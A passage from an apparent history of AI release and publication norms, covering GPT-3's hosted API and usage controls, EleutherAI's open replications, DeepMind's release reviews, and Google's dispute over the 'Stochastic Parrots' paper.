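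The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, were more serious. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed or syndicated nearly 100 articles in about a dozen online publications. A Russian operation ran a fictitious think tank in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation and produced forged documents and fake audio recordings. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the highest rating it had given, the Iranian articles in Category 4, and the Iranian operation's social media comments, which drew little response, in Category 2. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russian operation had in one case added to public tension between Ukraine and Poland.

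Tadepalli's essay appeared a month later and does not mention these cases, so its description of such operations as "hilariously" ineffective is too sweeping. But the operators used more than AI. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the think tank's published material appeared to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The Russian operators used AI mostly to draft internal reports, according to the passage in Il Tempo. OpenAI said that AI made both groups more efficient and their language more fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those of earlier operations.

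In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a text generator gave these operators only some of what they needed. They still had to find editors who would print their articles, and the mass-produced comments, which most resembled what people had feared in 2019, were the least successful. OpenAI could trace this activity because the operators used its service. It has no comparable record of people who run downloaded models on their own computers, so its reports are a poor guide to how much deception involves open-weight models.

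## GPT-3 and access through a hosted service, 2020–2021

In June 2020, seven months after it published the largest GPT-2, OpenAI began to offer a much more capable successor, GPT-3. It did not publish the weights, but kept the model on its own computers and let people use it through an API. Robin, from OpenAI's policy team, described this to Shevlane as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". The API let OpenAI keep control of the model and charge for access, whereas staged release had only let it choose when to give up control.

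### Why students could not copy GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which was built in much the same way as GPT-2 but with a bigger model, more text and longer training. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. Shevlane cites estimates that its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, compared with 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, and that the training text was about 50 times larger.

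The extra size changed how people could use the model. Programmers usually had to train earlier models further on thousands of examples to make them do a particular job. A GPT-3 user could describe the job in the input and add a few examples, such as an English word with its French translation, and the model would often continue the pattern. On one set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with several, the best result then known for a model that could not look anything up. It still did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. Because users could adapt GPT-3 by writing instructions, they had less need for their own copy, so a hosted service suited it better than it would have suited earlier models.

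Training one copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in rented computing. Shevlane gives a figure on the order of $10 million for a model like GPT-3. The head of engineering at a North American university told "Cameron", Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI, that universities spread such costs over many papers and could hardly spend millions on one.

GPT-3 was hard to copy for technical as well as financial reasons. Connor Leahy, who had tried to copy GPT-2 alone in 2019, said that he could not have done the same with GPT-3. The model was far too big for one GPU, so engineers had to split it across many machines. Even running the finished model took hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people could not have used the weights if OpenAI had published them, although large companies could have.

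Shevlane calls this barrier a "compute moat". Nobody had published an equivalent model by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, although Cameron had thought the barrier was tiny and would last a year at best. OpenAI's restrictions could work without a monopoly, as long as everyone else with a similar model also restricted it. DeepMind kept its model private, and Microsoft and NVIDIA did the same with the one they built together. Two smaller companies, Cohere and AI21, sold access through APIs under rules much like OpenAI's. Shevlane found places in AI21's terms of use where the company's own name linked to OpenAI's Charter.

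### From a "dull" paper to a product

OpenAI had GPT-3 for a long time before it published the paper on it in May 2020. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI delayed the paper by some months because of worries about artificial general intelligence, then released "just a really big, dull paper" full of graphs and analysis. OpenAI published no blog post about it, and the paper did not display samples of GPT-3's writing prominently. It did report that readers struggled to tell GPT-3's news articles from those written by people, which was the danger OpenAI had emphasised with GPT-2.

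Meanwhile, other staff were working on the API. According to Cameron, it began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI learned more about its models when more employees could try them. Then people noticed that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron mentioned "a slight incentive to try and make some money". In this account, Cameron did not give preventing misuse as a reason for creating the API.

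OpenAI announced the API on June 11. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that it would start as a free two-month private trial, and remarked that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse. In mid-July, early users began posting what they had done with GPT-3, and demonstrations of it writing working software spread widely, drawing the attention that its researchers had tried to avoid.

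On September 22, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for use in its own products. The word "exclusively" was confusing because OpenAI (2020) said the same day that the deal would not affect anyone's access through the API. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) made the same point. The license was exclusive in that, according to Shevlane, only OpenAI and Microsoft had the model itself.

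By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and the service produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). On November 18, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in the countries it supported, saying that better safeguards had made this possible.

### How OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-3

Until November 2021, a would-be user had to apply and wait for approval. A developer who wanted to build GPT-3 into a product then needed a second approval before the product went live. In that review, OpenAI (2020) asked:

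- whether it currently supported this kind of use;
- how open-ended the application was;
- how risky it was;
- how the developer planned to deal with misuse;
- who the end users would be.

An open-ended application, which produced any text on request, would in effect have given GPT-3 to people OpenAI had never approved. OpenAI therefore preferred products that limited subject or length, or had a person check the output. *Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) gives the example of a chatbot for mathematics questions. The developer inserts each question into a fixed template containing a few sample answers and a polite refusal to discuss a presidential election. GPT-3 then tends to refuse other subjects outside mathematics too. OpenAI could check automatically that the developer kept using the template.

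Customers also had quotas, which limited large-scale misuse and made it harder to copy GPT-3 by training another model on its output. By default, the API showed only the five most likely candidates for each next word, presumably also to hinder copying. Robin thought that only one of OpenAI's biggest customers could have copied the model this way.

Nobody could read 4.5 billion words a day, so OpenAI relied on software to flag suspicious text. Cameron described a program built to recognise political content and find out whether anyone was using GPT-3 for election propaganda. OpenAI also gave developers a free filter for their own products. If OpenAI found a harmful use, it could cut off the customer, change the rules or alter the model. Changes to the rules or the model applied to everyone at once.

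Shevlane describes two cases that show what this monitoring could and could not catch. In April 2021 it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI detected this through its monitoring and had the game's makers add a filter. Players complained about privacy and about false alarms, such as one triggered by a reference to an "8-year-old laptop". Robin admitted that OpenAI had watched for political content but had not expected this use of the game.

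OpenAI did not notice the other case. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, had a doctoral student with access to GPT-3 run prompts for self-help articles. Porr posted roughly one a day for two weeks without saying that a machine had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped by choice. The text contained nothing forbidden, and the deception lay in where Porr posted it, which OpenAI could not see from its own computers. OpenAI was therefore better able to catch prohibited content through the API than ordinary prose used to deceive, though it had feared deceptive prose most in 2019.

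With the API, OpenAI could refuse one use of GPT-3 and allow the rest, so it could act on risks that it had hardly discussed with GPT-2. Its guidelines treated medical diagnosis, classifying people by protected characteristics and sorting tweets by political sentiment as risky uses. When OpenAI ended the waiting list, its rules banned nine categories of content, including harassment, political campaigning, spam and malware. It also banned adult content because its software could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material.

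### Weights and API compared

The table shows what each form of access allowed around the end of 2021.

| Activity | Someone with a model's weights | A user of the GPT-3 API |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | On any computer powerful enough | On OpenAI's computers, for a fee and within a quota |
| Choose what to use it for | Freely in practice; a licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot see them | Only for what OpenAI permits, and OpenAI can monitor the text |
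| Train it further | Freely, including to remove safeguards | From December 2021, on OpenAI's servers |
| Examine the numbers inside the network | Yes | No |
| Change or remove parts of the network | Yes | No |
| Give the model to someone else | Yes, by copying the file | No |
| Keep using it if the developer objects | Yes | No |
| Repeat an old experiment on the same model | Yes | Only while OpenAI keeps that version available |

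Researchers also wanted the training data and copies of the model from different stages of its training, neither of which the final weights would have given them. "Jan", a language researcher whom Shevlane interviewed, explained that GPT-3 impressed people by doing tasks it had apparently never practised, but without the data nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that the data did not contain the answers. Brown and colleagues had checked for this problem and thought it had little effect on most of their results. They marked or left out a few results that it might have inflated.

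### Structured access

Shevlane turned such arrangements into a general proposal and called it structured access. The developer controls how users interact with an AI system. This is meant to prevent harmful use, intended or not, and to keep users from getting around the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system.

A developer can build controls into a model or into the procedure for using it. To prevent a model from being used to diagnose illness, for example, the developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Neither measure achieves much if people can retrain the model or build another one without the restriction, so the developer also has to protect the weights and the information needed to replicate the model.

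Most debate about publication norms had concerned which information to release. Shevlane argued that this approach was too blunt for software, because no part of the information enables only the good uses. Microsoft had published DialoGPT without the code for producing replies, so the model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute could use it fully. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, not only at fake news, so Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. A hosted model allows finer control, because its owner can permit some uses for some people and withdraw access later.

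A developer can also try to protect a downloadable model, for instance by encrypting the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key. Shevlane expected this to be "an uphill struggle" but sometimes unavoidable, as with self-driving cars, which cannot depend on an internet connection.

Critics objected that such control concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets anyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Governments could set rules for hosted services, and regulators could enforce them more easily through one company that sees every use than by searching a whole market. Shevlane also doubted that less powerful people would gain most from open models, since employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss.

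This is a good argument for hosted access under public rules. No such rules covered GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021, so OpenAI decided alone. Cameron told Shevlane that small companies shouldn't be making these decisions but had to while there was no decent regulation.

### Researchers who depended on OpenAI

The API served many more researchers than the four GPT-2 partnerships had. By November 2020 more than 15 universities had free access, and some of their senior researchers oversaw several projects each. Outsiders used the API to test GPT-3's mathematics and truthfulness, and one group documented its persistent bias against Muslims. Early users also got better computer code out of GPT-3 than OpenAI's own researchers had.

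Still, OpenAI chose who could use the service. In September 2020, its academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants. OpenAI was starting with a very limited number and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Personal contact seems to have helped. Shevlane saw one researcher complain on Twitter about having no access, then thank OpenAI's technology chief for it the next day. Shevlane got access after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview. OpenAI was deciding who could investigate the faults of its own product, though it may have had good reasons for each choice. Even after the waiting list ended, the service was not available in China or Russia.

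Quotas limited what people could study once they had access. A researcher called "Frankie" described a student who had to work out which experiments the monthly allowance would cover. Free access also caused difficulty for OpenAI, because one academic group that had it briefly became the company's third-biggest customer.

The most serious scientific complaint was that nobody outside OpenAI could examine the model's internals. Leahy gave Shevlane an example from open models. His group trained small programs to detect qualities such as rudeness or humour from the activity in each layer of a network. The programs did better with each deeper layer but failed at the last, where the information had apparently vanished. An API user sees only the model's output and so could not have discovered this. Robin answered that researchers still understood so little about small models that they could do this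 kind of work without the largest ones. That was reasonable in 2021, provided that somebody published good small models and that the large ones did not behave in new ways.

### Whether safety or revenue decided it

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open weights. First, sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, few organisations could afford to run such large models, so a service would bring them to smaller businesses. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, which made an API feel "inherently safer" than a release it could not take back. VentureBeat quoted the safety argument at the launch in June 2020, so OpenAI did not add it to answer critics when it updated its post that September.

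In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had asked developers who became less open to publicly explain why, and OpenAI did so with some candour. But when safety and profit favour the same decision, it is hard to tell which mattered more. Cameron's account of the API's origin points to research and revenue, whereas Robin connected the API with the unfinished debate over GPT-2. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI arrived at this form of control "almost by accident", and suspects that it would have withheld the weights for a long time even without a product.

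Cases where the two aims conflicted are more informative. OpenAI turned away business when it banned political campaigning and adult content, and it imposed an unpopular filter on an existing customer. This suggests the safety rules had some force, although a company might do the same to protect its reputation. But OpenAI also launched a product that made GPT-3 famous when its own researchers wanted as little attention as possible. Several safety researchers left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions reports that they left over OpenAI's commercial strategy.

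Leahy thought the GPT-3 paper was a greater danger than access to the model. Before GPT-3, he told Shevlane, researchers had looked down on simply making models bigger, and the paper showed everyone that it worked. He believed nearly all the harm was done the moment OpenAI published the paper. Controlling the API could not undo that, and groups in China and South Korea soon built large models of their own.

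### EleutherAI's attempt to build an open GPT-3

Leahy had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, but he now wanted an open version of GPT-3. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate the model, according to EleutherAI's history of the group. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*. Anyone could join, and members did nearly all the work in public.

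OpenAI had not published its training data, so EleutherAI's volunteers collected about 800 gigabytes of varied text, which they called the Pile. The group released a paper about it on January 1, 2021.

Computing power was harder to get. Google lent EleutherAI TPUs under the same programme that had helped people copy GPT-2, but not nearly enough to train a model the size of GPT-3. By December 2020 the members were ready to give up on a full-sized model. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that was moving into cloud computing, offered to buy the hardware if EleutherAI would test it and work out what customers needed for training large models. EleutherAI would then use the hardware to train a model and give the model away. Leahy told Shevlane in April 2021 that CoreWeave had ordered hundreds of GPUs, but a worldwide chip shortage was delaying them.

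As in 2019, companies that wanted to promote their computing services were willing to help people copy OpenAI's work. In March 2021, Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, complained in his newsletter that Google advertised its responsible AI principles while helping to release models like OpenAI's in a way that let it "sidestep accountability". A member of EleutherAI replied that the head of Google's programme knew exactly what the group was doing.

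The aim was a free model as large and as fast as the full GPT-3. Leahy told The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* that it could be ready as early as August 2021. What EleutherAI managed that year was much smaller:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Size relative to the full GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | Spring 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | About 1/135 and 1/65 |
| GPT-J | Summer 2021 | 6 billion | About 1/29 |

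OpenAI had trained eight sizes of GPT-3, including versions with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so EleutherAI's models roughly matched the mid-sized versions. The gap with the largest version mattered because Brown and colleagues found that larger models did better on most tasks and gained more from examples in the input. According to Phang and colleagues, who exclude an 11-billion-parameter model that performed badly, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were each the largest publicly downloadable model of their type when released. InfoQ (2021) also reported that GPT-J improved training efficiency by 125% over the largest GPT-Neo model.

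People could not always run the models they downloaded. Users complained that even the version with 2.7 billion parameters was too big for their machines. Shevlane suggested that an API was in a way more open because people could use it, and Leahy agreed that in some ways it was.

### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI wanted to give outsiders the access OpenAI had refused them. The group later told the US Senate that withholding GPT-3 had stifled research into what such models could do, where they failed and how they were biased. Leahy told VentureBeat that he expected convincing machine-made content to become cheap whatever his group did. He thought the group could do the most good by giving researchers with few resources something to study, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

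EleutherAI also published a response to worries about misuse. It argued that a very small number of dangerous people and organisations would do nearly all the damage. It said well-funded groups were already building large language models and named six, including ones from China and South Korea. EleutherAI concluded that keeping the technology from bad actors was futile and that delay solved nothing, so the best course was to let everyone else study and use it.

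The list shows that rich organisations could build large language models, but not that a spammer or a small propaganda outfit could. Those who could use a published model but not make one were in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". An API could exclude them. Robin also worried about them and told Shevlane that an open equivalent would undercut OpenAI's rules among the least scrupulous users.

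Leahy worried more that researchers would build very powerful AI before they knew how to make it follow human intentions. He thought preventing this would require understanding how such systems work internally. He told Shevlane that controlling access was "basically trivial" by comparison, because a system nobody can direct is dangerous no matter who uses it.

If Leahy was right about the danger, this was a better argument for open models than the claim that withholding was futile, because an API user could not do the research he had in mind. But by Robin's reasoning, much of that research needed only models the size of GPT-J, not the full GPT-3, and these smaller models gave less help to anyone who wanted to mass-produce convincing text. Leahy also blamed OpenAI for speeding up the field by publishing its results, yet EleutherAI's own data and code made it easier for others to train large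 models. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that open research can spread dual-use information. They write that EleutherAI thought seriously about each major release but could not examine everything its members discussed in public, and relied on members to share information responsibly.

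## Review of papers and models inside DeepMind and Google

EleutherAI discussed its releases on a public chat server, but company laboratories usually decided in private, through pre-publication review. This was a check of a paper or model for possible harm to others or risk to the company. DeepMind and Google's research division both belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, but each had its own review procedure.

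Shevlane describes the big industrial labs as largely academic in culture, but their managers could still block a paper, even if they rarely did. A doctoral student whom Shevlane calls "Campbell" thought a company paying someone $200,000 a year could simply tell them to follow its norms.

### What Google's reviewers looked for

Google's researchers needed approval before they submitted a paper to a conference or journal. In Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), eight current and former employees said the standard review looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, gave a similar account in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). He said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the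 quality of the literature review.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, described a more demanding review process in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that a team from several departments reviewed papers, required two weeks to do so, and often asked for changes or even found a paper unsuitable for submission. Both descriptions may be accurate, because reviewers seem to have treated some subjects much more cautiously than others.

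*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning was held up for months while managers debated whether the company should publicly discuss discrimination by software. It also describes Margaret Mitchell's first paper at Google, on detecting smiles equally well in people of different races and genders. Mitchell, who joined in 2016 and later led the Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, chose smiles partly because they seemed a cheerful subject, but still had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers. The prospect of review could therefore influence what people studied as well as what they published. One employee told Simonite that resistance increased as research came closer to search and advertising, the oldest and most powerful parts of the business.

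Microsoft gave its researchers more freedom in at least one case. Gebru worked there in early 2018, when she and Joy Buolamwini showed that face-analysis services from IBM and Microsoft were nearly perfect on white men but very inaccurate on Black women. Gebru had given her bosses little warning that the study covered a Microsoft product. A product manager questioned her about the study, and the laboratory then used its homepage to promote a newspaper story about the findings. Microsoft deliberately kept its research division fairly separate from the business.

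None of this was about misuse by outsiders, which was OpenAI's worry about GPT-2. In March 2019, staff of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI organised a dinner where researchers and corporate managers discussed whether companies should add a check for malicious uses to their reviews, but did not agree. A Partnership employee told Shevlane that one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major company laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check, so at least one large laboratory's new review did not cover misuse.

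### DeepMind's remarks on GPT-2

DeepMind said little in public about OpenAI's decision. In *Unsupervised learning*, a June post on DeepMind's website, Graves and Clancy (2019) reproduced a story written by GPT-2 and warned that people could use generative models, which produce text, images or sound, to fake evidence. They were encouraged that others were working on detection and public awareness, and were discussing "limiting the availability of trained generative models". But they argued that researchers needed to work on such models to understand them and reduce the risks.

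In its August update on GPT-2, OpenAI listed Graves and Clancy's post as a discussion of "the importance of appropriate publication norms for generative models". This description was generous, because the post gave the subject only half a sentence. Graves and Clancy welcomed the discussion about limiting access, but they did not commit DeepMind to anything or say whether OpenAI had been right.

### The Institutional Review Committee

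*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) is DeepMind's fullest account of its own review procedure. An Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members came from fields including machine learning, ethics, safety, engineering, security and policy. They followed a set of operating principles, which included sharing knowledge responsibly and not working on weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

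In principle, this review was broader than Google's standard one because the committee looked at projects as well as finished papers. It could therefore raise a problem before researchers had spent a year on the work. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that members regularly suggested changing or slowing down research, and identified projects that needed outside advice.

However, they give no example of research that the committee slowed or stopped. They also do not say whether it could block a paper on its own, how it voted, or what happened if DeepMind's management disagreed. All five worked for DeepMind and chose to describe a release that had gone well. Their post is good evidence that the committee existed and had a part in AlphaFold's release, but outsiders can learn very little from it about how strict the committee was.

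### The AlphaFold releases, July 2021

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which biologists otherwise have to work out by slow and expensive experiments. Before a major assessment of such programs in 2020, DeepMind realised that AlphaFold might do extremely well and began to consider how to share it and what could go wrong. Because its staff lacked expertise in many of the relevant areas, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

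The main security question was whether AlphaFold would help somebody make a harmful protein. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the consultation made it clearer that AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, because many practical obstacles remained. Future advances would need separate assessment. Many of the specialists consulted argued strongly for free and widespread access, because many areas of science could use the predictions.

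The specialists also persuaded DeepMind to include AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions in the release, which it had considered leaving out, and to give a clear measure of confidence for each part of a protein. Biologists would then know when to rely on a prediction and when to use another method. The specialists urged DeepMind to give direct help to groups working on neglected tropical diseases, which attract little research money.

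The committee then endorsed a set of releases. In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code alongside a paper in *Nature*, and opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public body. According to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*, the first version held more than 350,000 predicted structures, including those for every human protein. By September 2022 the database had grown to over 200 million structures, and DeepMind knew of no misuse.

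This consultation was more thorough than OpenAI's before it announced GPT-2, and DeepMind held it before the release rather than between stages. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the specialists were right to examine what an attacker would still need after getting the published work. But the case was easy because the advice favoured openness, openness brought DeepMind prestige, and AlphaFold had no obvious criminal use. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later told TIME that the assessment had found that "the benefits far outweigh any risks". DeepMind's account omits the specialists' names and individual advice, so readers have to rely on its summary of their conclusions.

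### Gopher, December 2021

In December 2021, DeepMind published a paper on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model larger than GPT-3. At the same time, it published a separate study that listed 21 ethical and social risks of language models, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation and deliberate misuse. DeepMind did not release Gopher's weights.

Other researchers could read how Gopher performed and what DeepMind thought might go wrong with such models, but they could not test either themselves, because DeepMind offered no public API like OpenAI's for GPT-3.

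Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not mention Gopher, so no account like the one for AlphaFold explains who advised on the decision or what alternatives the committee considered. The risk study gives good reasons for caution with the weights, but commercial interest favoured the same decision, as it did with GPT-3.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

A year before DeepMind published its risk study, Google tried to keep its employees' names off a paper on much the same subject. The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to do so together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Margaret Mitchell and three other members of the Ethical AI team.

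The title, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", compares a language model to a parrot that repeats words without knowing what they imply. The paper reported no new experiments. It reviewed earlier research, with 128 references in the draft that MIT Technology Review obtained from Bender, and described four kinds of risk:

- **Cost.** Training uses a great deal of electricity. The draft cited a 2019 estimate that training Google's BERT once produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Rich organisations get most of the benefit from such models, while climate change does most harm to poorer communities.
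- **Data nobody can check.** Text from the web includes racist and sexist language, and under-represents people with little internet access. The collections had become too large for anyone to document, so nobody could know what a model had learned from them.
- **Misdirected research.** Companies could make money from models that manipulate language well without understanding it, so less effort went into other approaches, including smaller and more carefully chosen datasets.
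- **Deception and error.** Fluent text can mislead people about an election or a disease. Machines also make mistakes that readers do not notice. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested him.

Google had a stake in the paper's subject because its search engine used BERT, which the paper mentioned more than a dozen times. But the paper also discussed OpenAI's GPT-3. Margaret Mitchell expected people to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road". Dean had known about it since October, when he told Gebru that he would learn from reading it.

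### The order to withdraw it

Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper to a conference on fairness and technology. In late November, Megan Kacholia, an executive in Google's research division, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. According to Gebru, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

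Kacholia gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a list of objections and told him to read it to her but not to send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes, which Simonite used, the list contained no requests for specific edits. It included complaints that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak, and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. In the next message, Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm that she would withdraw it or remove the names.

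On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made sure that her team could cope. In the second, to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, she accused Google of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge was accountable for the results.

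Google ended her employment the next day. Kacholia wrote that the company could not meet her conditions, that she should leave sooner than she had proposed, and that parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

### Whether Gebru resigned

Gebru said that Google had fired her. Dean told staff that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that "we accept and respect her decision to resign". Fortune (2020) reported both versions, and later writers disagree. Shevlane writes that she resigned, whereas Platformer wrote in its headline that she was fired. According to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*, Bengio, her manager, did not know of any resignation.

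The two sides largely agree on what the emails contained. Gebru made her departure conditional on Google's answer, so Dean had some basis for calling it a resignation. But she had proposed to leave at a later date, to be arranged, and Google ended her job immediately, citing her conduct as a reason. That is closer to a dismissal than a resignation. Either way, Gebru disputed the review of her paper and lost her job within about two weeks.

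### Google's stated reasons

Dean objected that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it was approved and submitted before the reviewers had commented. He also said the reviewers found that it "ignored too much relevant research", and mentioned newer work on making large models more energy-efficient and on reducing bias.

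A group of Google employees disputed this in an open letter. They said that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper beforehand and that both a subject expert and Bengio had approved it, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). By December 7, 1,600 employees and more than 2,600 outsiders had signed a letter of protest. Gebru said that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the paper, and had heard nothing for two months except requests for updates.

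These accounts are partly compatible. Colleagues may have read drafts for weeks while the official reviewers got the paper a day before the deadline. The authors may therefore have rushed the formal process, but they did not hide the paper from everyone, since Dean conceded in his email that somebody had approved it.

The complaint about quality is harder to accept as the full reason. The draft cited some work on smaller, cheaper models and on measuring bias, though it argued that this work was not enough. Reviewers who think a paper omits relevant research normally ask for a revision. Gebru had offered one, and Bender said she was open to adding references. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

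Google's alternative demand was that its employees remove their names from the paper. Bender and her student could then have published the same text with the same omissions. Removing the names would have protected Google from association with the argument, but it would not have corrected any weaknesses in the paper or kept dangerous information from anyone.

The evidence that somebody at Google opposed the paper to protect its search business is reasonable but circumstantial. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision, but Simonite, after extensive interviews, could not establish exactly who wanted the paper stopped or why. Some people at Google suspected a rivalry with other teams that worked on responsible AI and had closer ties to its products. Google said that managers had withheld details because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. Her earlier complaints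 about the treatment of women and Black employees had also strained her relations with management.

Google failed to stop the paper. Its authors presented it at the conference in March 2021, and it became far better known than anyone had expected. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists the authors as Bender, Gebru, the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". It does not name the other Google authors.

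### The "sensitive topics" review

Later in December, Reuters reported that Google had added another stage to its review that year. Three employees said it began in June. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. These subjects included the analysis of faces and emotions, the classification of people by race, gender or politics, and bias in Google's own services. They also included China, Israel, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. According to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Google declined to comment.

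That sentence treats harm to the public and embarrassment to Google as parts of one problem, for the same people to handle. Reuters described three papers that authors had changed after interventions by the company:

| Subject | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's | Raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation; mentioned YouTube | Says such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity; no references to Google products |
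| Understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Says the authors used Google Translate, and separately that they corrected inaccurate translations |
| Language models that repeat their training data | Explained that this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | Leaves out the legal risks |

In the first case, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The third paper showed that a model could reproduce personal details and a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally about lawyers' changes to what seems to be the same paper, comparing the changes to "Big Brother stepping in".

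There is strong evidence that Google influenced these papers, because Reuters had seen or heard internal correspondence, but there is weaker evidence of how often this happened. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and three altered papers are a small share of that. But researchers leaked these cases, and nobody outside Google could count any others, or the projects that people never started because the subject was on the list. Reuters could not establish whether "Stochastic Parrots" itself had gone through the new stage.

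Each change can be defended. Lawyers have a duty to stop a company from carelessly admitting liability, and a computer scientist may well be wrong about European privacy law. The third paper still reported its main finding, which other developers needed to know. The first change is more troubling because it turned a warning about recommendation systems into something like praise for them, and readers could not know that the authors' employer had asked for a more positive tone.

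### What Google changed

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised in December to look into Gebru's departure. In a memo quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, he accepted responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru objected that he had apologised for the effect on Google, not for what the company had done to her.

The inquiry ended on February 19, 2021. Google declined to disclose its findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), but announced changes to how it handled research, diversity and employee departures. Dean apologised for not handling the matter with more sensitivity. Google would now consider progress on diversity in senior executives' performance reviews. Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had shown interest in Gebru's paper, took charge of the responsible AI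 teams.

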